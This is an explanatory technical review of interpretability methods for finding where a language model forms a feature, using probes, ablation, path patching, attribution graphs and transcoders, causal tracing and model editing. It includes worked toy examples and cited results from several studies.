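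Splitting a head's write by source token may also identify only the last position that held the information before the head read it. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that information about the subject had often already reached the words that express the relation. The researchers prevented those words from attending to the subject and looked at what a later head took from them. For "Fact: Mike Trout plays the sport of", the right sport fell from second place to fourth in the part of the head's write that came from the relation words. The effect varied, and for Michael Jordan the right sport rose from second to first. A researcher who credited "plays the sport of" with the answer could therefore be crediting information that came from the athlete's name.

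### Work spread over several layers

Suppose layers 3, 4 and 5 each add 2 along a feature's direction, and a later neuron responds only if the total exceeds 5. Each layer contributes a third of the total. Removing any one of them lowers the total to 4 and stops the neuron from responding, so a test that removes one layer at a time would make each layer look solely responsible, even though no single layer computes the feature.

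Features often have more than one source. When Laptev and colleagues removed one of a feature's closest matches from the layer's input or from a write, the feature weakened less if another match was active. Several early MLPs also seem to contribute to factual recall, although Geva and colleagues' ten-layer interventions can't show how evenly. The source layer can also vary with the text. In Lawson and colleagues' results, the same feature was active at different layers for different tokens, so calling something "a layer 12 feature" may describe only an average.

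Some computations are concentrated in one or two layers, as with the MLPs that write massive activations. When a computation is spread across more layers, a claim about a range of layers is easier to defend than a claim about one. But if the range was chosen only because its layers have high scores, the claim still depends on the other assumptions.

### Dating a feature by the rise in a probe's score

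Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, tried to find the layer at which a model forms a concept. Their method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, starts from the "belief point", the layer where the average probe score of the positive examples rises most steeply, and traces which features contribute to the probe's score there. They rejected the layer with the most accurate probe because the stream may just be carrying information that the model formed much earlier.

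The reported belief point in Gemma-2-2B is layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for multi-step reasoning and 14 for truthfulness. A sudden rise in accuracy at a layer is better evidence of new computation there than high accuracy alone, but it can have other causes.

The score is the dot product of the state with the probe's unit-length direction, so it depends on the state's norm, which usually grows with depth. Suppose the cosine between the state and the direction stays at 0.2 while the norm goes from 100 to 150 to 225. The score then goes from 20 to 30 to 45, and rises most at the second step, although the state is no better aligned with the concept. If the cosine stays fixed at this value and the norm grows by the same percentage at every layer, the largest rise always comes at the last layer.

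Norm growth alone would tend to put the belief points for all four concepts in similar late layers, but two of them are near the middle. This is some evidence that the method also detects something specific to the concept. However, Palit and colleagues also required the probe's accuracy at the belief point to be close to its maximum, which could have ruled out the late layers for some concepts.

Using only the positive examples can also mislead, because their average score can rise without moving further from that of the negative examples. If the positive average goes from 5 to 15 while the negative average goes from 3 to 13, the gap is still 2. A layer may have written something unrelated to the concept that raised both scores.

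Copying could also produce the rise. Palit and colleagues read the state at the last token of each text, so an attention head that brings in information from an earlier word can raise the score suddenly. They also fit a new direction at every layer. If w_l is the direction at layer l, the change in score is

```
w_(l+1) · h_(l+1) − w_l · h_l  =  w_(l+1) · (a_l + m_l)  +  (w_(l+1) − w_l) · h_l
```

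The first term on the right is what the layer wrote along the new direction. It can be split into an attention part, which may be copied from another token, and an MLP part, which can't have come directly from one. The second term comes from applying the change in the probe's direction to the existing state. The belief point doesn't distinguish among these three sources.

Layer 22 looks especially doubtful as the layer where the toxicity feature forms. Probes could detect toxicity from the early layers on. Palit and colleagues also found that two features in the first layer's transcoder, which respond to expletives, slurs and insults about intelligence, were strong predictors of how confidently the probe would classify a text. When either was active, the predicted score moved by more than 17 points. The steep rise at layer 22 may therefore come from that layer strengthening or gathering information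 that was available from the words at the start.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the method placed truthfulness at layer 1, where the probe was right only 55.2% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so this placement is hardly informative. It would be safer to use the gap between the two groups, divided by the typical norm of the state, and to report the attention and MLP parts of the rise separately.

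### Dating a feature by the sign of the MLP writes

Scherbakov and colleagues looked at the writes themselves. Each of their feature directions is a difference between two average states, so it splits into differences between average writes just as a state splits into writes:

```
v_l = Δe + Σ_(b<l) (a_b + m_b)
```

Here v_l is the feature direction at layer l, Δe is the difference between the average embeddings, and a_b and m_b are the differences between the average attention and MLP writes in layer b. The researchers measured each MLP term with the projection ratio, first against the direction entering that layer and then against the direction at the end of the network. A ratio of −0.1 means the MLP removes a tenth of the feature.

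In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the median MLP write over 259 concept pairs was negative through much of the first half. It became positive at layer 19 when measured along the final direction, but stayed negative until layer 22 when measured along the current direction. The same writes give different results because the directions change with depth.

The change of sign at layer 19 isn't specific to the concept, so it doesn't show that the MLPs start to compute the concept there. The two stories in each pair share their characters and starting situation, so Scherbakov and colleagues could also compute a direction for the situation. The MLPs treated the concept and the situation in nearly the same way, removing about 10% of each at layer 10 and adding about 4% to each at layer 22. The switch from removing to adding seems to apply to story-level information in general.

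The earlier removal isn't specific to the concept either. When the researchers pushed the stream along different directions at layer 10, the MLP canceled 34% of the push along a typical random direction and 19% along a typical concept direction. Pushes along directions with more variance generally shrank less. In the middle layers, a push along a concept direction shrank almost exactly as much as one along a principal component with the same variance. This resembles the damping that Dam and Gopalakrishnan found.

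Attention's write at layer 19 was larger and more specific, adding about 18% along the concept direction compared with 11% along the situation direction. Some of this could be copying. The average score at a token also depends more on its context in later layers. Its correlation with whether the current word was typical of one side fell from 0.36 in the first layer or so to 0.075 by the output. Its correlation with the preceding words was 0.44 at layer 22.

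The figures for layer 22 suggest that the MLP is doing more than amplifying. Pushing the stream along a concept direction made the MLP write about 4% of the push in the opposite direction, yet its actual write along the concept was positive. If both medians hold for the same concepts, the positive write has to come from other information in the stream. The MLP may be forming the concept from that information. But the information might already include the concept, stored along a different direction, in which case the MLP is only moving it.

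Scherbakov and colleagues compared the layer where the sign changes with the layer where a probe had the best signal-to-noise ratio and the layer where steering worked best. To steer, they added the feature direction to the stream at one layer and had another model rate how strongly the resulting text expressed the concept. The last column of the table gives a much simpler guess, the halfway point of the network.

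| Model | Layers | MLP write turns positive | Best steering layer | Best probe layer | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 19 | 19 | 23 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 23 | 22 | 24 | 21 |

The change of sign is within one layer of the best steering layer in all three models. The halfway point is within two layers, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers tested steering only in roughly the middle third of each network, which made close agreement more likely. The best steering layer isn't sharply defined. In Qwen3-8B, every layer from 16 to 24 scored at least 90% as high as layer 19, the best one.

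A formula that uses all the writes gives stronger evidence. For a vector added at layer r, Scherbakov and colleagues estimate how much of it the MLPs leave intact, or amplify, by each later layer. They multiply this by the positive MLP write at that layer and add up the results:

```
E(r) = Σ_(b≥r) m_b⁺ × Π_(r≤k<b) (1 + g_k)
```

Here m_b⁺ is the MLP write in layer b along the final direction, or zero if that write is negative. The growth factor g_k is the MLP write in layer k divided by the total that the attention and MLP sublayers have written along that direction so far. For example, if two later MLPs remove 10% and then 20% of the running total, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

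The formula's best layers are 19, 15 and 23, which are also where the MLP write turns positive. But it also predicts how well steering works at the other tested layers, with rank correlations of 0.91–0.96 between the predicted and actual ratings. The researchers didn't fit the formula to those ratings, so these are successful predictions. In the formula, a vector added too early shrinks as it passes through the middle MLPs, and one added too late misses some of the layers that would reinforce it. The best steering layer therefore depends on what later layers do with an added vector, and the model may have formed the concept well before that layer.

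## Evidence that can locate a computation

To find the layer that formed a feature, researchers have to change what a layer reads or writes and see what happens next.

Take the claim that layer 14's MLP forms feature F at the last token of a review. F is the reviewer's real opinion from the earlier example, the product of wording p and tone s. The review is sarcastic praise, so p = 1, s = −1 and the real opinion is −1. The MLP writes −3 along F's direction, which could happen in at least three ways:

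1. The MLP forms F by reading p and s and writing 3 × p × s.
2. The MLP amplifies F. An MLP in layer 9 has already written −1 at this token, and layer 14's MLP writes three times the value it reads.
3. The MLP amplifies a copy of F. A head in layer 12 has brought the −1 from an earlier token, and layer 14's MLP triples it.

The contribution score is −3 each time. A split might show the earlier −1, but not if the model stored it along a different direction.

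### Averaging out the write

In mean ablation, a researcher replaces the MLP's contribution at this token with its average over many texts, lets the later layers recompute, and measures the change in the model's output, which here could be the logit for "bad" minus the logit for "good".

If this difference shrinks, the verdict depends on something the MLP wrote at this token, but the MLP may not have formed F. When positive and negative opinions are equally common, the MLP's average write along F is 0. Ablation then moves the total along F from −3 to 0 if the MLP forms F, and from −4 to −1 if it only amplifies F. If a later head responds only to values below −2, it stops responding in both cases and the verdict fails.

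If removing the MLP's contribution didn't change the verdict, that would count against the MLP's importance but wouldn't refute the claim. Later layers may have compensated for the loss, or the model may form F without needing it for this answer. Measuring F immediately after layer 14 would avoid both problems, but it would only confirm the contribution score.

The average can also be a value that the MLP never writes. Every review in this example produces a write of 3 or −3, so later layers never receive the average, 0, in normal use. Using the write from another review avoids this problem, because the MLP does produce that value. Either replacement also removes everything else the MLP wrote at this token, so replacing only the component along F is more specific.

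### Patching the output and the input

To patch the output, a researcher records the layer 14 MLP's output on a sincerely positive review and inserts it into the run on the sarcastic one. If the verdict flips, the output carries information that determines the verdict. The flip doesn't show whether that information was first computed at layer 14 or was already in the residual stream.

Changing one part of the MLP's input at a time and measuring the write along F is more informative than patching the whole input. Patching the whole input adds nothing, because the MLP then produces the write that the researcher could have inserted directly.

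| Changed in the MLP's input | Write if the MLP forms F | Write if it amplifies F |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | −3 |
| Tone, from sarcastic to sincere | 3 | −3 |
| Wording, from positive to negative | 3 | −3 |
| Both tone and wording | −3 | −3 |
| Value along F, taken from a review with the opposite opinion | −3 | 3 |

The results in the middle column would be strong evidence for the claim. The wording patch is needed because the output of an MLP that simply wrote 3 × s would also flip when the tone changed. If none of the patches changes the write, F probably reaches the MLP along a direction that the researcher hasn't found.

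Researchers more often patch the whole residual stream at a token, one layer at a time, and look for the layers where the answer flips. That wouldn't settle this claim, because a state taken from a sincerely positive review before layer 14 already encodes that review's wording and tone. The later layers would then produce the opposite answer even if no layer had computed F by that point.

The table can't show whether the MLP is amplifying a local feature or a copy, because F is already in the MLP's input in both cases. To tell them apart, the researcher has to find which component put F there.

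### Patching one path

Path patching replaces one component's write in the input of one later component, while all other components still read the original. To test the claim about F, a researcher would replace each earlier component's write in the input of layer 14's MLP and measure what the MLP writes along F.

If swapping the output of layer 9's MLP flips the result, and that output contains F, then layer 14 is amplifying F. If swapping the output of a layer 12 attention head flips the result, the head may have moved F from another token. But it may have moved only the tone, in which case layer 14's MLP still forms F.

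A sincere negative review can help separate these possibilities because it has the same real opinion as sarcastic praise (−1) but the opposite tone. The researcher replaces the head's write on the sarcastic text with its write on the sincere review. If the head carries F, the MLP still writes −3. If the head carries tone, the MLP now combines positive words with a sincere tone and writes 3. If the head carries F, the researcher then has to repeat the tests at the token it copied from, since some earlier layer formed F there.

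Kevin Wang and colleagues used path patching in 2023 to map a circuit of 26 heads for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. According to Chen and colleagues in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Wang's team identified which heads were connected and how. For example, heads that suppress the repeated name act on the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output, which changes where the copying heads attend.

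This precision requires many tests. GPT-2 small has about 11,300 pairs of components (heads or MLPs) in which one can feed the other, before separating queries, keys and values. Each test also needs a suitable second prompt, which Chen and colleagues point out isn't always available. And if two heads both bring F to the token, swapping either one alone may change very little.

### Tracing features through an attribution graph

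Transcoders let researchers examine many connections at once, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses them to trace circuits through MLP sublayers. A sparse autoencoder feature for F would show that F is present after layer 14. A transcoder feature also has input weights, which show what it responds to.

An attribution graph connects these features for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues define the strength of the connection from a source feature s to a target feature t as

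```
A(s→t) = activation of s × w(s→t)
```

The weight w includes every route through the stream and the attention heads that bypasses other MLPs. With attention patterns and normalisation scales frozen, the connections into a feature add up to its input before the activation function. A feature for "positive words, sarcastic tone" might receive 2 from a wording feature and 2 from a tone feature, and become active because the total of 4 is above its threshold of 3.

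A single transcoder feature can't represent p × s by reading p and s. If h(p, s) is the feature's total input, made of one part from p and another from s, then

```
h(1, 1) + h(−1, −1) = h(1, −1) + h(−1, 1)
```

If sincere praise and sarcastic criticism both push the feature above its threshold, then sarcastic praise, sincere criticism, or both must also do so. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint, and they found signs of it in arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59, features for the pair of final digits 6 and 9 come before a feature for sums that end in 5.

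Evidence that layer 14 forms F would therefore be several features in that layer, each for a particular combination of wording and tone, with connections from both and an output vector along F. A strong connection from an earlier F feature at the same token would suggest that the layer amplifies F, while a connection through an attention head from an F feature at another token would suggest that F was copied from that token.

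Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce goes into error nodes. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* writes the split as

```
a = Σ_i x_i d_i + ε
```

where a is the original activation, x_i and d_i are the feature activations and directions, and ε is the error. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so a feature driven mostly by them can't be traced further back. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this with a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph couldn't show what had activated the features for refusing.

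Frozen attention can also hide the main step of a computation. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". Heads probably attended to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this. If a head brought F to the last token of a review, the graph could show the transfer but not why the head attended to the token F came from.

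An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so its connections are hypotheses about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested them by changing features in the original. Suppressing the features for the final digit 6 in 36 + 59 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, as if it were adding 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for the final digit 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would give a final digit of 2.

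These tests are less demanding than they look. If a graph shows feature A activating feature B, suppressing A will almost always suppress B when attention is frozen, because the test uses the same output and input vectors that define the connection. Effects downstream of B are more informative. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to push features to negative values to change the output, and they usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

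### One feature that writes to many layers

Ameisen and colleagues mainly used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a_k holds the activations of the features that read at layer k, and D_(k→l) holds their output vectors for layer l, the predicted MLP output at layer l is

```
ŷ_l = Σ_(k≤l) D_(k→l) a_k
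```

If layer 9 writes −1 along F and layer 14 amplifies it by writing −3, a single feature can account for both writes. The feature reads at layer 9 and has one output vector for layer 9 and another, three times as long, for layer 14. The graph then has no separate step for layer 14's amplification.

Cross-layer transcoders make graphs much shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, which cross-layer transcoders reduced to features in layer 1. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. A feature the transcoder missed is also less likely to break a shorter path. Repeated amplification may be common because the residual stream grows with depth.

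But the layer where a feature reads is a property of the replacement model. The training objective rewards accurate MLP outputs and sparse features, and doesn't require a feature to read at the layer where the original model does the corresponding computation. In the amplifying case, the feature correctly identifies layer 9 but doesn't show what layer 14 does. In the forming case, the location could be wrong. If wording and tone are both in the stream by layer 6, features that read there could predict the −3 that layer 14's MLP writes. The graph would then place F's formation at layer 6, even though the original model's layer 6 MLP wrote nothing along F.

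Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a cross-layer transcoder has a different causal structure from the original model. In the Copenhagen example, ordinary transcoders showed that Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph can't show this interaction.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the problem in a toy model of Boolean logic whose real circuit is known. The cross-layer transcoder represented a multi-step computation as a sum of single-step ones. This matched the model's behaviour but obscured the intermediate steps, and common sparsity penalties could encourage it. The paper also reports preliminary cases in real language models where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. The work was a one-week project, so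 it is better evidence that the failure can happen than of how often it does.

Ordinary transcoders can also go wrong by learning a different mechanism from the one they imitate. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows that this can happen even for a function as simple as the absolute value, which a network can compute exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

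*fmxcoders* found a related mismatch in crosscoders, sparse dictionaries trained jointly on several layers. The features' output weights were spread evenly across the layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively drove each feature's activation. A feature's output weights can therefore be a poor guide to which layers its activation depends on.

### How faithful the replacement is

For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder had 10 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged across layers. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%. Transcoders trained with the open-source library *CLT-Forge* (2026) left about 20–30% of the variance unexplained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

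*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that adding the errors back makes the replacement model match the original activations exactly on the chosen prompt. This match follows from how the errors are defined, just as the running sum follows from the architecture, so it isn't evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

Changing both models and comparing their responses is a better test. One layer after a change, the responses in the 18-layer model and its error-corrected replacement had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The responses diverged considerably more in later layers, and larger dictionaries didn't fix this. A connection from layer 13 to layer 14 is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain that begins in layer 3.

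Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another by ablating the first feature and measuring how much the second changed. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects was 0.72. The estimates are therefore useful for choosing which connections to test, but not reliable enough to treat each connection as established.

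### Which writes selected the output

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen and colleagues trace connections without training a replacement. They describe every head and MLP as a lookup:

```
output = φ(S) U
```

The function φ turns the scores S into weights on the component's values U. In a head, the scores come from comparing queries with keys, and the values come from the source tokens. In an MLP, the scores are the neurons' inputs, and the values are their fixed output vectors.

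Each attention score can be split among the earlier writes to the residual stream because the head reads their sum. Splitting only the head's output would show which token it copied from. Splitting the scores as well shows which writes made the head attend to that token, information that attribution graphs with frozen attention omit. Chen and colleagues divide the credit at each head equally among its queries, keys and values, then repeat the process on the components that supplied them.

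To test the claim about F, a researcher would first look at what activated the neurons in layer 14's MLP. If the input came from earlier contributions that carry wording and tone, that would suggest the MLP forms F, whereas input from an earlier contribution that already carries F would suggest the MLP amplifies it. If much of the input came from a layer 12 head, the researcher could trace that head's values back to the source token.

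The method recovered connections that path patching had found in the name-completion task. Over 100 prompts, heads that suppress the repeated name had a median rank of 1 among the attention heads feeding the copying heads' queries, and a median rank of 10 among those feeding the copying heads' keys.

Chen and colleagues also compared the scores with the effects of ablation. They subtracted a component's write from the input of all later attention sublayers, or all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between score and damage within a layer was 0.72–0.96. Some agreement is expected because longer writes tend to have higher scores and do more damage when removed. The test also measures general importance, so it can't confirm where the model forms a particular feature.

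Splitting the scores doesn't show what an intervention, such as removing one contribution, would do. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 2 from wording, 2 from tone and −3 from a constant bias, so its activation is 1. Wording and tone get equal credit, but removing either leaves an input of −1, which reduces the activation to 0. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and present their method as a complement to intervention.

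### Finding a fact and editing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing. They added noise to the embeddings of a fact's subject until the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored internal states from the normal run and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Restoring the outputs of middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token had a particularly strong effect, and editing the weights of one of these MLPs could change the model's answer.

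Hase and colleagues (2023) found that a successful edit does not confirm the location identified by causal tracing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they compared how strongly tracing implicated a layer for each fact with how well an edit at that layer worked. Tracing was almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit. The two were related in one variant of the editing task, but even there the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

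Hase and colleagues' result shows that where information passes through the network is a different question from which weights are easiest to edit, so causal tracing may still be right about the first. For example, if layer 14's MLP writes −3 along F, an edit that makes layer 10 or layer 16 write 6 along F can reverse the sign of the running sum, although neither layer formed F. For the same reason, a successful edit at layer 14 would be weak evidence that F was formed there.

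Causal tracing also can't separate forming from amplifying, because restoring layer 14's write would return −3 along F in both cases. And the noise may put the model in a state that no real text would produce, so the later layers may respond differently than they normally do.

### Patches that work through a spurious path

A patch can change the answer exactly as predicted even if the model doesn't use the supposed feature. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied methods that learn which direction to patch by searching for one along which swapping values between two texts has the effect that a hypothesis predicts.

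The example begins with a deliberately false hypothesis, that a subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose a model's state consists of two numbers. The first is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the second is −0.5 for both. The model chooses "are" if the second number is above 0 and "is" otherwise, so it chooses "is" after either subject.

We can also patch along the diagonal (0.707, 0.707). The difference between the "woman" and "man" states is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this to the "man" state gives (0, 0.5), and the model outputs "are". The patch has converted a difference in gender into a change in number, which makes gender appear to control the verb. The new state also has a gender value of 0, which neither original text produces.

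Sutter and colleagues prove that this can happen with any invertible linear map if the states are separated clearly enough, and with a simple rotation under stricter conditions. They found such a patch in Pythia-1B for the gender hypothesis. They also found one for a plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Copying the supposed carry value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and their learned patches did this reliably.

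At layer 20, however, the problems with and without a carry differed along one direction, while the answer changed along a perpendicular one. Deleting the plane that contained both directions lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes left it at 99.12%, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The drop is small, though larger than most of the random variation. Sutter and colleagues caution that the model may have compensated for the deletion and that it might represent the carry nonlinearly. The result undermines the patch as evidence for a carry feature, but it doesn't show that the model has none.

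Makelov and colleagues (2024) had already made a similar argument about patches that combine a direction the model ignores with one that is normally dormant, calling the results interpretability illusions. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine feature can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using such a direction doesn't make a patch misleading. Sutter and colleagues instead object to combining two causally unrelated directions, whether or not the model uses each for something else. They admit that "causally unrelated" is hard to define in a deep network, so their criterion is clearest for unrelated concepts such as gender and verb number.

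For the claim about F, a learned patch at layer 14 might similarly make a difference in tone affect the verdict. One check is whether unpatched reviews with opposite real opinions already differ along the part of the direction that changes the verdict. Sutter and colleagues found this pattern for ordinary subject-verb agreement. Singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions where the model chose the matching verb.

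Even a patch along a sensible direction may change more than F. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoder features on sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features responded to only one of these concepts, but steering the top feature for one concept often changed the others too. A researcher who patches F should therefore also measure whether the patch has changed the wording or the tone, since either change could affect the verdict without going through F.
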